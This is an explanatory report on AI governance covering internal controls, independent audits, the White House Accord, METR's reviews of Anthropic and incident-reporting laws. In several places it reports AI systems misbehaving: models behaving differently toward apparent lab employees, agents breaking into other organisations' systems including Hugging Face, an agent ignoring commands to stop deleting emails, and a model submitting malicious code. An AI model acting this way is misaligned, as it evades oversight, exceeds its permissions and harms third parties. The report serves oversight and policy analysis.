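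AI systems need monitoring after approval because the vendor may update the model, or a recession may change which customers apply. A hospital that relied only on the internal tests of Epic's sepsis tool, for example, would not have noticed how many cases the tool missed.

The fifth part is the power to stop the system. Besides a written policy, the bank needs someone who can switch the software off at any hour without calling a meeting, and loan officers who can still assess applications by hand while it is off.

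Internal audit checks whether the other five parts work. Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board or its audit committee rather than to the managers they examine. In a federal agency, the inspector general has a similar role. At the Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms, the inspector general reported in September 2026 that the agency's AI governance board had never met, more than a year after the deadline for convening it. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) adds that the inspector general found that the inventory left out a pilot project to detect fraud in pandemic loans.

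The agency's managers argued that the project was not high-impact, although it could flag people's loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and M-25-21 presumes that using AI to detect fraud against government services is high-impact. Without internal audit, the managers' opinion would have stood. The agency has since accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. It had published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

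### Unapproved tools, and policies nobody carries out

All six parts depend on the organisation knowing that somebody is using AI. An employee who pastes a customer's file into a personal chatbot account bypasses them all. The tool has no owner in the firm and nobody has approved it. The firm has no log to monitor and nothing to switch off, and an internal auditor who works from the inventory won't look for the tool.

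If an organization bans chatbots, staff may just use them on their private phones. Organizations usually give staff an approved tool instead, one that keeps records and protects data. An OMB official said in a speech covered by FedScoop that more than three quarters of the largest federal agencies had each given at least 10,000 employees access to a major chatbot. This reduces the temptation to use other tools, but the agency still has to find out what employees use the chatbot for. It may list the chatbot in its AI inventory as a single low-risk tool even if one employee uses it to decide benefit claims.

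Unapproved AI use is hard to measure. Employees have a reason not to admit breaking rules, even in a survey, and managers can't report use they don't know about. Some employees may not know whether their employer has a rule. Estimates are therefore probably too low, though a survey that counts every personal account as a violation would overstate the problem in firms that allow such accounts.

Likewise, a firm that reports having an AI policy has not shown that it follows the policy. Evidence that it does would be more specific, such as the proposals it has rejected, the systems it has stopped and the dates on which the responsible committee met. The Small Business Administration would have fallen short on meeting dates. If a firm has approved every proposal, the proposals may all have been excellent, or the committee may approve them without scrutiny.

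### What surveys of firms can show

The accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 leaders and found that 78% lacked strong confidence that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. The 78% presumably includes people who thought their firm would probably pass as well as those who were sure it would fail. A firm with sound checks but scattered records might also need more than 90 days to assemble the proof. There is no single recognised audit of AI governance, so respondents may have had quite different audits in mind.

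The main weakness is that firms with no controls are probably underrepresented, because people who answer a poll about AI oversight are more likely than others to work in a firm that employs specialists in it. A larger poll of the same kind of people would have the same bias. The number of respondents matters less. In a random sample of 950 people, chance alone would usually move the 78% by less than three percentage points. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled over 3,400 professionals in 2026, which would give a margin of less than two points if the sample were random.

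Both organisations also have an interest in the results, because Grant Thornton sells audit and advisory services and ISACA sells training and certificates in auditing AI. That interest can affect which questions they ask and which figure they put in the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false. The federal inventories have the opposite bias, because agencies want to look compliant. Most agencies still left many safeguards blank or unfinished, which is stronger evidence of a gap than the executives' doubts.

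In surveys, however, firms that have used AI longer are more confident, as the normal-technology view would predict if organisations learn to control AI by using it. But comparing experienced and inexperienced firms at one moment can't show that any firm improved. Suppose 100 firms start using AI in the same year, and 40 of them have strong checks from the beginning. If half of the other 60 give up on AI after it causes trouble, 70 firms remain, and the share with strong checks rises from 40% to 57% even though no firm has become better at oversight.

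The causation may also run in reverse, since a firm with good controls can approve AI projects sooner and so will have used AI longer by the time of the survey. Firm size could also explain the link, because large firms tend to adopt early and already employ lawyers, compliance staff and internal auditors. And confidence can grow because nothing seems to have gone wrong, but things would also seem fine to a firm that doesn't monitor its systems.

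Experience with AI did not guarantee that a federal agency was ready to check it. ICE had used its Hurricane Score model for seven years when its parent department, Homeland Security, missed the 2026 deadline. The Labor Department, which had one high-impact use, met it. Homeland Security had far more to check, so this comparison is not a fair test. A better test would follow the same organisations for several years and have outsiders periodically examine a sample of their systems, including systems missing from the inventory.

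## Whether there are enough independent auditors and standards

Governments and companies increasingly want independent auditors to check AI. Unlike internal auditors and inspectors general, these auditors don't work for the organisations they examine. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that six leading AI companies would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. But "audit" covers very different kinds of work, and few people can do the hardest kind.

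### How an audit works

Suppose a retail chain uses software to rank job applicants and hires an outside firm to audit it. The two first agree on the audit's scope, meaning the version of the software, the jobs and the period it covers. If the scope includes only shop assistants, the auditor can write a favourable report even if the software treats applicants for management jobs unfairly. They also need criteria more specific than "fair", which nobody can test, such as a requirement that the software recommend women at no less than 80% of the rate at which it recommends men.

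The auditor then needs access to applicants' records, the software and the staff who use it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks access to people matters most. An auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, he says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

The auditor then tests the software, perhaps by recalculating its recommendation rates from past applications or by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Auditors should report which criteria the software failed and how certain they are of the findings. Clients often see a draft of the report and may dispute it.

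Unless a law or contract specifies what must be published, the chain decides whether to publish the report, a summary or nothing. Someone then has to fix the faults, and the auditor has to return to check the repairs. An audit can go wrong at any of these steps, and a job applicant who sees only a certificate can't tell whether it did.

### Management systems, applications and frontier models

Some audits examine how an organisation manages AI, without testing any particular system in depth. The best-known standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. A certifier checks that the organisation has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects what it finds. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. It can show that the retail chain has a process for catching biased software, but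 not that the software is unbiased, because the standard sets no limit on bias or error.

An audit of a deployed application examines one system in one use, so it can measure how often the system makes mistakes with real applicants or patients. The result may not hold for another employer or for the next version. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new joint product from the American accountants' institute and the certification company AIUC that combines this kind of testing with an established examination of a company's controls. The auditors repeat the technical tests of the company's AI agents every quarter.

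Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, are harder to audit because they have no single use. Auditors look for dangerous abilities and tendencies and examine the developer's safeguards, but failing to find a dangerous ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models adapt their behavior to who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to give more cautious answers to employees of AI labs. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the written reasoning of newer models no longer reveals that they have recognized someone.

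Chiodo would sample what a model does when it seems unaware that anyone is watching. Steinhardt objects that such samples don't help auditors anticipate new problems. According to Krywko, no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of these models involves. The timing of audits is also unsettled. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, argues in its *June 2026 progress report* that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising for some risks than assessing one model at its public release. Companies use their models internally before release, so a check at release would come too late for that use.

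### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has required independent audits of hiring software since July 2023, longer than almost anywhere else. Local Law 144 requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to commission a bias audit every year, post the results and notify candidates, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The auditor can't be someone who helped develop or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

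The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a hiring tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women, the rates are 20% and 12%, and the ratio for women is 0.6. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other laws still forbid discrimination. The audit the law requires covers sex, race and ethnicity, but it doesn't have to cover age or disability. It also doesn't test whether the tool finds good workers, so software that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every group.

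For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, much as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because some may not have used such tools. The city's rules also cover a tool only if its output counts for more than any other factor or plays a similarly dominant role, and each employer judges for itself whether this is so. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an employer that breaks the law from one that the law doesn't cover.

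Some employers may also have preferred not to publish. The fine for a first violation is at most $500, although fines can build up daily. A published ratio of 0.6, on the other hand, could help a rejected applicant's lawyer.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025. He called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17 potential cases.

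The department relied heavily on complaints but received only two in the two years, even though thousands of people apply for jobs in the city every day. Applicants often don't know that software screened them, and those who do may have trouble complaining. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls about such tools to the city's helpline never reached the department.

The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. A second state audit, in September 2026, looked at the city government's own AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) notes that the city relies on its agencies to report which tools they use. Both audits found that the city relies on organisations to disclose their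 own use of AI. Illinois doesn't require a bias audit. Since January 2026, its law has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to give notice of AI use, according to a briefing from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The document is two pages long. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks developers of frontier models for four layers of control:

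- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord also contained no dates, but the administration and the companies agreed on some on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

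| What each company has agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check that models are safe | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

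The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They have to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor may have to agree to the scope of an audit before there are any criteria for it. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a statement that calls these "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company may write its own. An auditor could then truthfully report that a company meets its standards even if they are weak. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

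Avani Desai, chief executive of the American assessment firm Schellman, points out that the Accord also doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped to design the controls it is judging, or leave the biggest risks out of the scope. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties, and reports that make clear what they left out, but the Accord doesn't require anyone to publish a report.

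Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules on who may do them would probably bring it business. One of the Accord's signatories, Anthropic, is also a client and received its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman in January 2025. These interests don't make Desai wrong about what the Accord omits. Congress could fill some of these gaps. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft federal bill from June 2026, includes a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

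### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best available evidence of what an outside evaluator can learn about a frontier developer. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities Anthropic doesn't know about and that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong.

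In October, METR published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report, which includes details that the public version leaves out. This let them judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but not independently check the evidence, for example by running new tests or reading the models' logs.

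The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appear only in the confidential internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but didn't change their overall conclusion.

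METR has had different levels of access in other reviews. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. Anthropic had judged its model's abilities mainly from a survey of 16 employees. METR reviewed the risks of automated research again in November 2026, with much more access, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

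| Published | Subject | Evidence METR had | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage | Unredacted drafts and other non-public material | Risk low |
| May 2026 | Automated research | The report and some non-public material | Report doesn't adequately support its conclusion |
| October 2026 | Misalignment | The internal report only | Risk probably low, but report far from adequate |
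| November 2026 | Automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but an early-warning threshold plausibly crossed |

These reviews cover different subjects and models, so access doesn't explain all the differences between them. The November work shows more directly what access can add. Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate on the central estimate, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to two.

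Readers still can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to keep it from rival developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion, but can't see the evidence. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether they mattered. Under the terms of the October review, Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it didn't remove anything.

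Preparing records for an outside reviewer also helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. In July it had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests and found three cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, its staff found a fourth case in a set that the scan had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The discovery of the fourth case did not depend on any analysis by METR.

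### How independent is an embedded evaluator?

From 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and office space. They can publish their analysis without the company's approval, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that every frontier developer accept such evaluators, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

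Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors. Bank supervisors work for the state, and a bank can't send them away, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. METR doesn't take cash from AI companies for its work but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside.

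Working inside the company could further weaken an evaluator's independence. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo, who wants auditors to have access to people above all, also expects auditors to befriend staff and find it harder to criticise them. Auditors will miss things if they never talk to engineers, so the need for access conflicts with the need for independence.

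METR's record doesn't look like that of a captured organisation. It has twice called Anthropic's arguments inadequate, and in November it said a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed while the company's chief executive was calling for a slowdown. However, the October review was done without the new inside access, and the November findings came out only three weeks after that access began. Nobody yet knows how METR's staff will write after two years inside the company. Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish an unfavourable finding but can't make Anthropic act on it.

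### How many auditors there are

Nobody can count the people qualified to audit frontier models, because there is no agreed qualification. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and only some of them evaluate models. If each of the Accord's six signatories took in a team of six, as Anthropic has, the teams would need 36 people, roughly METR's entire staff. Six may also be too few, since Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team to check that role's work. Such specialists can earn far more at the companies they would audit.

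The pace of METR's work is another sign of auditing capacity. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the month ending 16 March. The November review of Anthropic's automated research covered models as of 15 July, almost four months earlier. An audit can still be useful after four months, for example by exposing weak monitoring, but the company may be running a newer model by then.

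The supply of management-system auditors is easier to expand. Many certifiers already audit information security under similar rules, and an accreditation body checks their competence. Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set requirements for certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. It defines who qualifies, the question Desai raised, but only for audits of management systems. A firm that is good at inspecting policies and records may have nobody who can test whether a model will help someone make a weapon.

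In the EU, private or public organisations called notified bodies will assess some high-risk systems before sale. In June 2026, some member states, including Spain, still had no authority that could approve such bodies. The AI Act requires outside assessment mainly for certain biometric systems and for AI in products that already need it, such as many medical devices. Developers of most other high-risk systems, including those that rank job applicants, assess themselves, so the shortage of auditors is smaller than it would be if these systems also needed outside audits.

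### Will demand produce good auditors?

Some evidence supports the hopeful view that firms will train auditors once customers pay for audits. The accountants' institute and AIUC launched their joint product without any law requiring it, and AI developers sought ISO/IEC 42001 certificates voluntarily. The Accord will add six large customers at once. Buyers of AI might also demand audits before signing contracts, as they already do for information security.

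The developer pays for an audit, but the people who rely on it, such as patients, regulators or other companies, can't easily see how good the work was. Suppose one firm offers a three-month examination that may delay a product, another offers to read the client's documents for two weeks, and both will produce an "independent assessment". A developer that only needs to say it hired an auditor will be tempted by the second firm, and the careful firm will lose business unless it also becomes less thorough. Financial auditors also face pressure to be less thorough, even though they are licensed and inspected.

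*I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary associated with the audit firm A-LIGN, says credible rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Such rules could also protect established firms from cheaper competitors that do good work. Desai concedes that audits could become too expensive for small developers, and wants requirements to match the risk.

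New York's experience suggests that weak demand for audits is a danger, as well as lenient audits. The city's law gave employers a reason to buy audits, but they could decide that it didn't apply to them, and few had cause to fear an inspection. The Accord's terms also create only weak demand, because a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty. Demand may be stronger in practice, since six famous companies are easier to watch than hundreds of employers.

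Several changes would make lenient audits less attractive. Someone other than the client could choose the auditor, as the EU's AI Office can when it appoints experts to examine a model. Companies could be required to publish the scope and main findings of their audits, so that readers could spot a narrow one. A public body could also repeat a sample of audits and bar firms that miss obvious faults, a job the Accord gives to no one. The Comptroller did something similar in New York, where a second look at just 32 companies showed that the city's reviews were unreliable.

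## What incident reporting captures and what it misses

Auditors and inspectors can examine only a small share of the AI systems in use. Incident reporting could catch some of what they miss, because everyone who uses a system can learn from one well-documented failure. But most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from the news, and the laws that require developers to report incidents cover very few events.

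### How the two main public records are made

The AI Incident Database grew out of work that the engineer Sean McGregor began in 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that AI companies were repeating each other's mistakes, whereas the aviation and nuclear power industries collect records of their failures and learn from them.

Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database. According to Our World in Data, human editors review the entries using public sources, and near misses count as incidents. The editors group all reports of one event under a single incident number. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed 962 incidents with 4,743 reports, or about five per incident. If the same system later causes similar harm for the same reasons, the database treats the repeat as a "variant" of the known incident.

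A single incident entry can cover one victim or thousands. One entry covers Discord's automated moderation, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images, while another covers a single fake video of a politician in Kosovo.

The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. TechRound counted 346 for 2025, perhaps because the editors were still adding events from that year. The available figures for 2026 count new entries, regardless of when the events happened. The editors added 108 in the three months to January 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), 109 in the next three months and 148 from May to July.

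Atherton, who compiles these roundups, warns that clusters of entries partly reflect what the editors chose to research. Reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press for earlier cases. As a result, 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the other main record. Its software scans a commercial feed of news articles and groups those about the same event. It classifies each event as an incident if harm occurred, or a hazard if harm could plausibly follow. When Anthropic warned investors and the public about existential risks from AI, for example, the software classed the news as a hazard.

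The OECD's monitor recorded an average of 92 incidents a month in 2022 and 324 a month in 2025, and Help Net Security reports a peak of 435 at the start of 2026. The 2025 rate amounts to almost 3,900 incidents a year, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database records. Both track AI through the same press coverage, so most of the difference must come from how they select and count events.

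Both records also depend on what journalists can see. TechRound's figures come from the news site Cybernews, which found that 179 of the 346 incidents in 2025 involved deepfakes. Someone who sees a fake video of the president can recognise it and call a reporter, but job applicants rejected by software often don't know that software was involved. Of the 148 entries from May to July, Atherton puts 27 under scams and 25 under political influence, but only eight under public-sector power and automated institutional decisions and five under economic harms such as secretly scoring job applicants. These records contain little about hiring and public benefits, which lawmakers single out for stricter rules.

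### Why the counts can't give a rate of harm

The number of entries depends on three things:

entries = amount of AI use × harmful events per unit of use × share of those events that get into the record.

Entries in the AI Incident Database rose by 55% in 2025. That could mean people used AI more, each use became more dangerous, or journalists and editors found a larger share of the harm. The count alone doesn't show which of these happened, so calculating a rate of harm requires a measure of how much people used AI.

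Surveys of American workers provide several measures of AI use that could serve as denominators. The table shows what the 55% rise would mean under each measure if the share of events recorded had stayed the same.

| Measure of AI use | Growth in a year | Implied change in incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at least a few times a year (Gallup, to August 2026) | 18% | Up 32% |
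| Daily use at work (Real-Time Population Survey, to November 2025) | 32% | Up 18% |
| Employees who use AI daily (Gallup, to August 2026) | 60% | Down 3% |

Depending on the measure, AI's harm per user rose by a third or fell slightly. Gallup's three figures also cover a later year than the incident counts and describe American workers, while the incidents come from many countries. None of these measures suits deepfakes, because the victim of a cloned voice may never have used AI. A suitable denominator would be the number of fake recordings people make, which nobody counts.

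The assumption about recording is also doubtful. In the middle row, incidents per unit of use rise by 18%, but if journalists and editors had found 10% of harmful events in 2024 and 12% in 2025, the true rate of harm would have fallen slightly. The OECD points out that incidents have declined as a share of all AI news, so growth in press coverage of AI could be enough to explain the rising counts. The declining share doesn't show that AI has become safer, since it would also fall if newspapers published more articles about AI companies' stock prices.

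To calculate a rate of harm, the number of harms and the number of uses must come from the same place. Suppose a hospital's software reads 50,000 scans a year. Radiologists re-read a random 1,000 of them and find 12 serious errors, a rate of 1.2%. If they find 20 a year later, the software has probably got worse, regardless of press coverage. The sample needs to be random so that it includes errors that no patient or doctor noticed. Developers could publish confirmed incidents per million conversations, since they know how many conversations their models have. Few do anything close to this. According to CalMatters, a Stanford group that tracks transparency found that only three of 13 AI companies regularly report incidents.

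Without such data, the public records are better for learning what can go wrong than how often it does. An employer considering an AI agent can read about one that reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite her commands to stop, and ask the vendor how its product would respond to the same commands.

### What developers have to report

Laws that require developers to report incidents could fill gaps in news coverage, since developers know about events that no journalist has seen. The table compares three laws and one bill.

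| Measure | What it covers | Who receives the reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with frontier models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same incidents | New York State | 72 hours |
| Article 73 of the EU's AI Act | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | 15 days, or 10 for a death |
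| H.R. 9333, a US federal bill | Flaws in AI systems, reported voluntarily | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | None |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Reports of other incidents can be very short. According to the text of the law published by CounselStack, they must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The OECD's common framework for incident reports, by comparison, has 29 criteria.

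California, New York and Illinois set a high threshold for what counts as a critical safety incident. All three define the term in the same words, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

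The first big test of the definition came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the breach met every part of the fourth category. The agents may have deceived OpenAI or just used every available means to finish the task. The breach caused limited financial damage and no injuries, which made it hard to show a higher risk of catastrophe. Settling these questions requires the details that a report is supposed to provide, so a developer can't always tell whether it must report an incident until somebody has investigated.

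In August, a deputy director of California's emergency services office told a legislative hearing that state officials had decided the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his stricter bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered it. Later in August, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposed definition covered only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

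Nobody outside the state government can easily tell what developers have filed, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests. The emergency services office must instead send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to California's official listing of the report. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying. If the first summary contains no incidents, readers won't know whether there were none, whether they fell below the threshold or whether companies failed to report them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

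Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident can be a death or serious harm to health, but also a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. Article 73, which requires serious incidents to be reported, applies only to high-risk systems, so it can have little practical effect until the postponed rules for those systems start in December 2027 and August 2028. A separate article already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act doesn't require authorities to publish the reports they receive.

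H.R. 9333 would set a lower threshold for reporting but would not make reporting mandatory. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have NIST set up a national database of AI "flaws", meaning conditions or behaviours that let a system violate a safety or security policy, whether or not they have harmed anyone. For incidents, NIST would only study whether voluntary tracking would be useful and worth the cost, and report to Congress within three years. House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

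A rival bill, H.R. 9477, would require developers of highly capable models to report incidents. They would have seven days to notify the Secretary of Commerce and would face penalties of up to $2 million per violation, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*.

### Why firms keep incidents to themselves

McGregor always intended companies and governments to share their own incident data, but after eight years they mostly don't. *From Incidents to Insights* found that very few developers and deployers responded when the database's editors invited them to reply to entries about their systems.

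McGregor blames liability. Someone suing over a faulty product has to show that it caused harm, and the company's incident file may contain the proof. In American lawsuits each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so an engineer's honest account of what went wrong may become evidence against the firm. The danger grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting on the result. Many companies still collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the purposes of incident reports without describing anything as harm.

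McGregor thinks governments face a related problem, because collecting data on harms can increase the liability of powerful companies, which gives them reason to fight it. Data on security flaws is less contentious, because software makers, their customers and the government all want to know about holes that attackers could use. Governments have also shared such data for decades. He therefore advises them to start with AI security incidents and add other kinds of incidents later.

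If liability is the main obstacle to reporting, firms should report more when the law protects them. Aviation's confidential reporting system, which shields pilots who report their own mistakes, supports this. California's SB 53 is a weaker test because its protection is incomplete. The public can't request a developer's report, but the reporting section of the law doesn't stop an injured person's lawyer from demanding the developer's internal records. A lack of reports in California could result from fear of lawsuits or from the high threshold for reporting.

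The 2022 US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure is a better test of McGregor's reasoning, which suggests that the law should have been fairly easy to put into practice. It concerns security, and Congress barred the use of companies' reports as evidence in lawsuits. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Protection from lawsuits can make firms more willing to report, but they also need to know what to report. H.R. 9333 at least addresses this problem first, since it begins with definitions and voluntary reports.

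The disclosures of summer 2026 only partly fit McGregor's account. He expects companies to share security incidents more readily than other incidents, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, although no state law clearly required them to. However, OpenAI did so on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, so it may have had little hope of keeping its part secret.

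His advice would also leave outsiders with less information. He suggests that companies have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This could make products safer, but patients and regulators would learn nothing about the original failures. Starting with security would also delay collecting data on biased hiring tools and wrong diagnoses, which usually involve no attacker.

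Fear of lawsuits can discourage companies from reporting incidents. SB 53 offers another way around this problem by giving whistleblower protection to employees who assess the risk of critical incidents. These employees don't share that fear, though they may still worry about their careers. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page also invites members of the public to report incidents.

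### How long the public waits

Even incidents that become public often do so late. In mid-2026, the AI Incident Database added an entry about a woman in Maryland whom police wrongly arrested in June 2021 after a facial recognition match. Such delays make the latest year look safer in the statistics than it will once the editors have added the late cases.

OpenAI's case shows how information about a single series of events can emerge piecemeal. The company noticed irregular activity in May 2026, and the public learned of the Hugging Face attack in July. Outside investigators published their findings in late August, but OpenAI had limited them to an 18-day period, and they had agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

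Investigation can delay incident reports, as can secrecy. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing an Anthropic model when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute had no product to protect, but it had to work out what the model had done and why, and it published its investigation in October. An earlier warning could have helped other organisations that were testing similar models.

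Arnold and Llerena propose that the law could require a simple notice first and the details later when a full report would get in the way of fixing the problem. That would shorten the wait, but only for incidents that the developer has noticed. Under SB 53, the 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and Anthropic found one of the break-ins by its models only in August, while it was collecting transcripts for METR. So a company that searches its records thoroughly will have more to report than one that doesn't.

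## Which uses of AI no one is assigned to check

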